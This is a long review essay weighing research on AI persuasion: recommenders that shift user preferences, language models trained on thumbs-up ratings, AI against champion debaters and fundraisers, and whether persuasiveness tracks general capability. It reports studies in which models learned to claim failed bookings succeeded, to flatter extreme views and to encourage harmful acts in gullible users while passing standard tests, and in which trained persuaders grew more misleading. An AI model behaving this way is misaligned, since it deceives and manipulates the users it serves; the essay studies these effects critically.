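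Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. The far-sighted recommender produced more engagement than the short-sighted one, 7.49 against 5.71. But judged by users' initial preferences, the items they chose were worth −0.08 under the far-sighted recommender, against 1.99 under the short-sighted one. The far-sighted recommender had led users to choose things they would have seen no value in at the start. When the researchers changed its reward to penalise such shifts, this value rose to 6.21 and engagement fell to 5.28. Engagement was about 30% lower, a loss they call slight, and it was also below that of the short-sighted system. Few companies would accept that loss voluntarily. The method also overestimated this value for the unpenalised system, at 1.28 instead of −0.08, though it still ranked the systems in the right order.

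In all three simulations, the researchers wrote the rule by which recommendations change users and made it possible for the recommender to perform better by changing them. The results are good evidence that common learning methods will exploit such an opportunity, but no evidence that it exists with real users. They also bear on whether influence is separate from general capability, because influencing the simulated users took almost none. Krueger and colleagues' recommender was a very small neural network, Kasirzadeh and Evans's was simpler still, and neither could do anything except recommend. Real people, however, are much harder to learn about than five simulated users described by three numbers each.

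It is also unclear how far ahead real recommenders optimize. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that most had traditionally been short-sighted, but that recommenders were increasingly being designed for long-run engagement, with notable work by YouTube and Meta. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun using reinforcement learning. Neither paper establishes how many steps ahead these systems count rewards.

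### Language models that learn from approval

Chatbot companies can collect a similar reward from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on such ratings, with other language models playing the users. The model had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

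In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because the simulated users rewarded support.

Not all real users would reward that, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and described those users as gullible or overdependent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The model still targeted susceptible users when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, because the tests included nothing like the conversations that triggered the behaviour.

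Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

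The therapy model exploited a weakness that users already had and didn't need to change them, so most of this isn't quite what Russell described. The closest match is a setting in which users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. This is a two-step version of the invented example, though Williams and colleagues concede that the setup is unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and added little harm. Their results suggest that short-sighted training on approval is already risky, but don't establish how much worse far-sighted training would be.

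El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over an audience instead of a single user. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, 20 simulated customers, voters or followers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each chose between two versions. The models then trained on the majority's choices and, in one variant, on the audience's stated reasons. Another OpenAI model checked the models' writing for false claims. The table gives the results for the variant with reasons. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat its original version 55% of the time.

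| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages flagged as misleading, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou conclude that models become less honest as they get better at competing, even when instructed to stay truthful. Their results support a weaker claim. The 188.6% increase in disinformation they highlight is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. In sales, Qwen's false claims increased by about 40% but it hardly won more often, so lying doesn't seem to have won customers over. For sales and elections, the paper's abstract also pairs gains and harms from different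 models or training methods, which makes them look more closely linked than they were.

El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. So at least some of what models learn from simulated audiences works on real ones. The result modestly supports the training meaning of "separate", because the training was brief and used only 1,024 products, which is unlikely to have made Llama better at solving problems in general. But choosing between two product descriptions is very different from changing one's mind about politics, and nobody tested the campaign statements on people.

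### What audits of YouTube found

People have accused YouTube's recommender of radicalising its users more often than any other. Early research gave conflicting answers. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) found that people who at first commented only on channels in two milder communities consistently moved on to commenting on videos from the alt-right, a far-right movement. This doesn't show that recommendations caused the change. One audit collected in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) found a filter bubble that was strongest for right-leaning users. Another, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, covered 800 political channels and found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and neutral ones.

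Most audits had no good comparison. A bot that clicks every recommendation may end up watching partisan videos, but the person it stands in for might have watched more partisan ones without any recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this with bots that started from real people's viewing histories. They took 125 histories from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while each of the others followed a simple rule, such as always clicking the top suggestion in the sidebar.

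The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences explain most of what they watch, and that recommendations, if anything, make their viewing more moderate.

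This is strong evidence against the popular claim that YouTube leads ordinary viewers step by step to extremism, at least for the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The bots ran in early 2023, watched at high speed and simulated only desktop viewing, so the finding may not hold for phones or for today's recommender.

The experiment is much weaker evidence against Russell's argument, because bots have no preferences to change. It treats each person's history as a record of what they wanted, but years of earlier recommendations may have helped shape those preferences. A system could also make people more predictable without making them more extreme, and a measure of partisanship would not detect that. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the program polarised left-wing users by showing them right-wing items. An auditor who looked only at the items' politics during that phase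 might conclude that the program was exposing users to a wider range of views.

Studies that follow real people over time come closer to testing the argument. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite two, including their own earlier work, first released as *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020). These studies found that, on average, people's viewing of radical videos didn't increase over many months and closely matched what they read elsewhere on the web. If YouTube had been radicalising its typical user, the studies should have found an increase. But they could easily have missed a change in a small group like the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

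### What data would settle it

Platforms could find out whether their recommenders change users in ways that benefit the platform. Carroll and colleagues' method requires a record of every set of items the system offered each user and which item the user chose. The records should come from several ranking systems, because data from only one makes it hard to predict what users would do under another. Platforms probably already have much of this data.

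An experiment would be more convincing. A platform could randomly give new accounts either a ranker that counts only the next reaction or one that counts months of engagement, and fill a small part of every feed with random items. Better predictions can't raise clicks on the random items, because the ranker didn't choose them. If people with the long-term ranker became more likely to click random provocative items, or if their reactions to random items became easier to predict, the ranker would have changed them. Engineers could also train a copy of the ranker on simulated users whose preferences never change. If the original recommended different items from the copy, it would meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering.

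Checking a chatbot would require comparing its replies to the same question from users with different histories, particularly users who tend to approve of bad advice. Williams and colleagues point out that only the company that trained the model can do this properly, because the check needs conversations like those in the training data.

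## AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Researchers have compared AI systems with human persuaders, from ordinary volunteers to champion debaters and professional fundraisers, because measuring a chatbot's effect on people's opinions doesn't show whether a skilled person would have done as well.

### From one exhibition match to ordinary volunteers

In 2019 IBM's Project Debater, a system built specifically for debating, faced Harish Natarajan, a former European champion, in San Francisco. The system argued that governments should subsidise preschool. Audience support for the subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, according to *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, an essay by someone who debated competitively for about eight years. Yet 58% of the audience thought the system provided the more enriching content, against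 20% for Natarajan. Noam Slonim of IBM said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that across 80 topics the system was still "somewhat inferior on average" to expert debaters.

Language models did better, at first against ordinary people. In 2025 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paired online volunteers with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, both human and AI debaters received basic facts about their opponents, such as age, sex and political affiliation (Reason, *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*). GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a person when it lacked those facts, but out-argued people 64% of the time when it had them, according to the summary quoted in Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*. The same year, Schoenegger and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude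 3.5 Sonnet with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. The model was often more persuasive, both when steering people towards correct answers and when misleading them, Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 414*.

Experienced debaters stayed competitive with AI for longer. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 written debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie, and ranked sixth of 21 by average score. However, the raters judged who had debated better, which doesn't show whether the debates changed their minds.

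### Finding the best human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues wanted human opponents for the AI who were as skilled, prepared and motivated as possible. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. Three measured opinions on British policy, and the fourth measured donations.

Some of the human persuaders were random members of an online survey panel. To find the panel's most talented persuaders, the researchers ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 entrants held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to face AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations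 in their careers.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
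| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | The same, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had other advantages too. They voted on which policies everyone would argue about, choosing those on which they expected to be most persuasive. On top of their hourly pay, they competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation. The bonus was £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, and averaged about £8.50. With this much money at stake, lack of effort is unlikely to explain why they lost.

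The AI persuaders were six models from four companies: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed them to persuade with facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive.

Human expertise made little difference. World-class debaters moved opinion only about a point further than the best members of an online panel, and the canvassers did slightly worse than those panel members. In eight hours of coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, saw how far each of their past conversations had shifted opinion, and looked up what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts. Their effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to 2.5, so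 the coaching may have had no effect.

No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. The highest estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI's average in the same experiments. These estimates could hide an exceptionally persuasive person, because the debaters held only about 20 conversations each per experiment, so the statistical method pulled each person's estimate strongly towards their group's average. The researchers also tried a method without this adjustment, and only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI. If everyone had been as persuasive as AI, chance alone would have produced about 16.

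AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it. Part of that difference may come from the scale, because someone who starts at 80 out of 100 can move up only 20 points. Even so, AI's lead did not come only from pleasing people who already agreed.

### Slowing the AI down

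The coached debaters seem to have been at a disadvantage mainly because they could write less than the AI. In the first experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to write at human speed and length. The software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Getting the length right was harder, because the models followed word limits only loosely, so each day the software reset the limit to bring the overall average back to the target:

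new limit = (target − share of data collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)

If the target was 50 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations (invented numbers), the new limit would be (50 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 40 words.

With these constraints, AI no longer had a measurable lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points, about the same as its lead over the debaters.

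Word for word, the models were about as persuasive as coached champions and not detectably better. That is still a very high standard, roughly twice the effect of a random layperson. But it suggests that AI has not discovered an irresistible way of phrasing arguments, since that should let it win at 50 words as well as at 300.

The constraint changed length and delay together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The platform had also already widened the gap in output. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the humans' messages, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser with prepared answers might do better on an ordinary messaging app.

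### How much of the lead comes from facts

Writing more gives a persuader room for more evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. They used software to extract these claims from every message and check them against the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12.

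Across the different groups of humans and versions of AI, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. AI's lead over humans disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, leaving a difference of 0.9 points that could easily be chance. Participants' ratings were consistent with this. When the researchers slowed the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

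The number of claims explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly 3 claims to fewer than 5. The constrained AI made 12 and only tied with them. The AI gained about 4 points by making 37 claims instead of 12, so if claims had the same effect for everyone, the constrained AI should have beaten the debaters by 3 or 4 points. Either champion debaters use each fact more persuasively, or the models argue badly when they have to be brief.

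Project Debater's defeat fits this too. The audience found its content more enriching, but the essay's author, watching as a debate judge, thought Natarajan used fewer facts and framed them more convincingly. The 89% figure for claim density, which is based on a small number of group averages, also can't prove that facts cause persuasion, since longer messages contain more of everything, including reassurance and concessions.

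Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders on average, while others were far less accurate. Participants could barely tell. Their suspicion that claims were made up had almost no correlation with how inaccurate the claims actually were. Someone who receives 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation has no time to check them.

### Donations and petitions

For the fourth experiment, the researchers chose a task that favoured the professionals. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

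In the revised version of the study, people who talked to AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus than people who talked to a canvasser, or about 15p more each. The version released in June 2026 put the difference at 10.8 points. In that version, AI raised donations by 17.2 points over the control group and canvassers raised them by 6.4. These figures are the source of the widely repeated claim that AI was "nearly 3x" as effective. That ratio is much less certain than the finding that AI raised more money, because the canvassers' effect had a confidence interval of 0.0 to 12.8 points. If their true effect was near the bottom of that range, the ratio would be very large, and if it was near the top, the ratio would be well under two.

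AI also scored higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques that participants rated, though the researchers had asked it to use only one. The largest difference was in helping people form a specific plan to give. These ratings make it harder to attribute the donation result to facts alone.

There was already reason to doubt that facts would work as well on behaviour as on attitudes. The study cites *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) for the claim that AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated. That paper reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised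 signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of conversation, giving 15 conditions. The conditions that most increased support for a petition were no better than the others at getting people to sign it (a correlation of 0.05). The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the correlation between changing attitudes and getting signatures was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the techniques.

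Averages from only 15 or eight conditions can't establish that the effects on attitudes and on signing are unrelated. By a standard calculation, the first experiment's result is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. Stronger evidence comes from how much people said they had learned, which, across the same 15 conditions, had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on attitudes and −0.15 with the effect on signing. The conversations also changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but produced signatures mainly among those who did.

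Political campaigns have long treated persuading opponents and mobilising supporters as separate jobs. A model's score on an opinion survey is therefore a poor guide to how well it could get sympathisers to act, which is the more valuable skill for many campaigns. But signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are small commitments, and neither study tested anything as consequential as a vote.

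### After five to ten months

By the follow-up survey in September 2026, the human persuaders' effect on attitudes had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and AI's had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9. AI's average lead shrank from 5.6 points to about 1.5. About 5% of the humans' original effect remained, a smaller share than for AI, but these percentages are very imprecise because the remaining effects are so small.

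Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people donated from a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, and people who return to a survey after months may differ from those who don't.

Because the persuasive effect fades, one conversation with today's AI does not permanently change most people's political views. It could still affect decisions made soon afterward. A fundraiser needs only one donation, and a campaign can concentrate on the last week before a vote.

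### Is this superhuman persuasion?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models were among those tested, covered the study under the heading "Superpersuasion" in *Import AI 462* and called the results "definitive" (Clark, 2026). Hackenburg (2026) had previewed the experiments at Cambridge in March in *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, subtitled "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion". The revised paper is more cautious. Its new title adds "in text-based dialogue", and in the conclusion the researchers claim AI superiority only over the experts they tested.

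*Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating* finds the evidence mixed and says the answer depends on what counts as a fair comparison. Competitive debaters speak aloud, work in teams and prepare without the internet, and AI hasn't yet mastered that form of debate. The comparison with unlimited AI is the right one for predicting what chatbots will do in the world, since nobody who uses a chatbot to persuade people will make it wait 92 seconds. The comparison at equal speed is more relevant to whether AI understands people better than a champion debater does, and it gives no sign that AI does.

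AI's lead in these experiments came largely from writing quickly and having many facts available. Breadth of knowledge is part of general capability, but speed mostly isn't, because even a mediocre language model writes far faster than a person. A model could therefore have a large advantage over human persuaders without being exceptional at anything else. The experiments included only six leading models, which are too few and too alike to test how closely persuasiveness follows general capability.

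The result is also limited to text conversations between strangers. The researchers note that AI's lead may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. A friend or a local doctor might beat both the debaters and the AI. Voice and video might also help humans, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening did not increase persuasion.

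The participants had also signed up for paid studies, so they gave an unfamiliar political argument 14 minutes of their attention. That much attention is hard to get outside a paid study, as Chen and colleagues found when very few people responded to their chatbot offer on Meta's platforms. A canvasser on the doorstep may still be better than AI at getting people's attention, though not necessarily their agreement.

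### Whether responding to facts is good news

Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, finds these results encouraging. In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, he argues that there is no "sinister magic" in a machine that persuades by producing more facts. In his view, if persuasion requires evidence, what someone can reasonably claim about the world limits what people can be persuaded of. He also expects people to keep their natural scepticism and decline most invitations to be persuaded.

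Stafford had made the argument at greater length in *Language models are persuasive* in December 2025, about two earlier studies of persuasion by chatbots. He compares language models to books, which can also be full of lies but haven't let their authors convince everyone of anything. He adds that any campaign will face opposing campaigns, and that if models start to spread falsehoods, people will trust them less and the models will lose their power to persuade.

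As far as is known, Stafford is right that AI persuades by giving people evidence. Participants were persuaded more when they got more evidence, and in one of the earlier studies he discusses, telling models to ignore the truth didn't make them more persuasive. If AI-written arguments replace misleading leaflets, people could be better informed even if the arguments contain some errors. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point, but also warn that persuasive AI could strengthen the companies that control it.

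An AI that persuades with facts doesn't necessarily lead people to the truth. People responded to claims that sounded factual, and could barely tell which persuaders got more of them wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also successfully steered people towards wrong answers, which shows that AI can persuade against the facts, at least for a while. Even 37 true claims can leave someone with a badly distorted view if they were all chosen to support one side.

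Stafford concedes that in one of the earlier studies the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, and says this sounds like the formal definition of bullshit. He answers that trust will erode over time. That requires people to find out that a model misled them, and participants in these experiments had no chance to. Researchers could test his prediction by showing participants a fact-check of their first conversation and then having them talk to the same model about something else.

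## Tests for manipulation, and whether the scores follow general ability

To find out whether persuasiveness rises with general capability, researchers need to compare persuasion scores with scores on other tests across many models of very different quality. The six leading models that faced the champion debaters are far too few. Researchers already have plenty of scores from other tests, and they use factor analysis to look for a common ability behind them.

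### How factor analysis works

Psychologists developed factor analysis for people. Someone with a large vocabulary also tends to be good at spatial puzzles, and the average correlation between two tests of human ability is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In research on AI, each model takes the place of a person. Suppose researchers gave a large number of models four tests and found these correlations (invented numbers):

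| | Coding | Reading | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Coding | | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Reading | | | 0.14 |

Factor analysis looks for a hidden score, one per model, that would explain these numbers. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the hidden score. If the hidden score is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for maths, 0.8 for coding, 0.7 for reading and 0.2 for persuasion reproduce the whole table. For example, the correlation between maths and coding is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Real data never fit this neatly, so software finds the loadings that come closest, and researchers add a second or third hidden score if the first leaves too much unexplained.

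Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the hidden score accounts for. This share is 81% for maths but only 4% for persuasion, and the average across the four tests is about 50%. So one factor can explain half the variation across the tests even when it has almost nothing to do with persuasion. Without the persuasion test, the average would have been 65%, and the common ability would have looked even more general.

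Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities there are. Finding a general factor in language models therefore means that the tested skills are correlated, but it gives no information about untested skills.

### What researchers found in language models

In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three abilities instead of one in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next piece of text, accounted for 82% of the variation. The statistical fit was poor with so few models, but a second method produced nearly the same groups of tasks.

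Burnell and colleagues also compared models with and without instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. Post-training may therefore raise one ability while lowering another, even though the two are positively correlated overall.

In the revised version of their paper, Ilić and Gignac analysed 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and maths, and found one general factor and a smaller one shared by knowledge and reading. They used scores downloaded in March 2024 for 3,862 models, many of them near-copies of one another, which they cut down to 591. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular standardised tests for AI.

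The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single capability index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of test scores that capture the most variation. The first sum captured about half of the variation, with similar positive weights on many different benchmarks. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. It was high for models that were good at operating computers but weak at vision and advanced maths. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness".

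Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but persuasiveness would rise with every new model in a deep world and only as far as someone trained for it in a contingent one. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's concentration on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at maths.

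Part of the general factor may also only reflect the models' age and size. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. A model from 2019 scores lower than one from 2025 on almost any test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the related criticism that factor models conflate a model's scale with its capabilities.

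The larger problem is that these researchers didn't test influence. Burnell and colleagues' tasks included recognising toxic comments and judging the tone of film reviews, but none required a model to change anyone's mind. The kinds of test that Ilić and Gignac used didn't require this either, nor did any of the 18 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists as having the most weight in its two components. Epoch AI also leaves out leaderboards such as WebDev Arena, which rank models by people's votes between two outputs, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Those votes record how people react to a model's output, though they don't measure persuasion.

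These studies therefore can't show whether influence is statistically separate from general capability. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the three-factor and one-factor results partly to the same weakness, a range of tests too narrow to cover the relevant abilities. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for correlates with the general component. A measure of persuasive effect on real people would be a good candidate.

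Anyone who tried this would have to allow for noise. By a standard formula, if the general score is precise,

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in measured persuasion scores that is real. With a true correlation of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5, researchers would measure only about 0.64 and might wrongly conclude that persuasion was a partly separate skill.

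### Persuading other models

Some researchers use language models as the audience because they cost much less than human participants. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its tests on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal.

Suppose a voter thinks a policy has a 30% chance of working and will support it only if the chance is at least 50%. If a campaigner always reveals the truth, the voter supports the policy 30% of the time. Now suppose the campaigner commissions a study that is always favourable if the policy works, and favourable three times in seven if it doesn't. The study is then favourable 60% of the time, and the policy works in half of those cases. A rational voter who knows these odds will raise the estimate to 50% after a favourable result and support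 the policy, so the campaigner has raised the chance of support from 30% to 60% without lying about the study.

Cheng and You scored persuaders by how far they moved a listening model on a seven-step scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The listener was always Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The persuaders tried to persuade it on 475 debate claims, using either one message or three rounds of conversation.

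| Persuader | Shift after one message (steps) | Shift after three rounds (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You conclude that persuasion improves with model size, but the table better supports the claim that more capable models persuade more. The two Llama models provide the closest to a clean comparison of size, and the larger one was barely more persuasive despite having nearly nine times as many parameters. The most persuasive models differ from the small ones in training as well as size.

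They also trained a model with only 3 billion parameters to persuade, rewarding it when the listener's view moved in the intended direction. The shift it produced after three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Most of the improvement carried over to two listeners not used in training, though the gains were smaller and less consistent with one of them. This supports the training meaning of "separate", at least with a simulated audience.

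*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), a master's thesis, isolated the effect of model size better by using four models from the Qwen 1.5 family, with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, as both persuaders and sceptics. Larger models were little better at persuading, and against the smallest sceptic the 14-billion model did slightly worse than the 1.8-billion one. The sceptic's size made much more difference. As a sceptic, the 7-billion model changed its answers the most, while the 14-billion model hardly changed them.

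Roy measured how much a sceptic's answers changed but not in which direction, so an argument that backfired would have counted as a success. The instructions also let persuaders choose which side to argue. The thesis is therefore only weak evidence that size doesn't help, though it suggests that results depend heavily on the listener.

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, asked whether a model needs to understand arguments in order to win people over. They collected 51 debates, 38 of them between a person and an OpenAI model. Of the people who faced a model equipped with formal rules of debate, 11% said they had changed their minds, which is about three people. Four other models and a group of professional annotators then judged the transcripts. On average, the models named the second debater, which was always an AI, as the winner 62%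 of the time, against 37% for the annotators. The models also often picked a winner whose arguments they had scored lower.

De Wynter and Yuan infer that a model can debate persuasively without understanding the debate. If they are right, persuasiveness could develop ahead of at least one component of general capability. But the models that judged badly weren't the ones that had debated well, so the experiment doesn't show persuasiveness and poor understanding in the same system. The annotators also agreed only modestly about who had won (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their verdicts aren't a reliable standard for marking the models' judgments wrong.

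### Why a model is a weak stand-in for a person

Changing the listener can alter the result more than changing the persuader does. When Cheng and You had DeepSeek-R1 send single messages to different models, it moved Mistral 7B by 1.48 steps and Llama 3.1 8B by 0.23. People vary too, but researchers can recruit a sample of voters to estimate the average effect on an electorate, which no collection of models represents. A thousand conversations with one model are closer to repeated tests of one person, with no memory of the earlier tests, than to tests of a thousand people.

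Models may also be persuaded for reasons that people wouldn't be. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which can make them too ready to agree. A chatbot has no party loyalty or friends to talk to afterwards, and it can't get bored and leave. A test on a model can't show whether persuasion lasts, since the model's "opinion" lasts only as long as the conversation.

Cheng and You checked their method by having 45 people read 149 transcripts. The readers generally thought the listener had changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This shows that the listener's behaviour looked plausible, but not that the same messages would have persuaded the readers, and the check covered only one pair of models. Cheng and You also cite earlier work in which models' ratings of persuasiveness matched human judgments poorly.

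Some tactics that persuade models also persuade people, as El and Zou found with product descriptions. Simulated audiences are therefore useful for finding tactics to test on people, but they are a poor basis for ranking models by persuasiveness, because the ranking might change with a different listener.

### A small trained model against GPT-4

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's training affects its ability to persuade people. In the study, 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state, and gave their opinions before and after each text. Some participants read neutral texts. The rest read texts tailored to their profiles by GPT-4 or by a version of Llama 3.1 8B at one of three stages of training.

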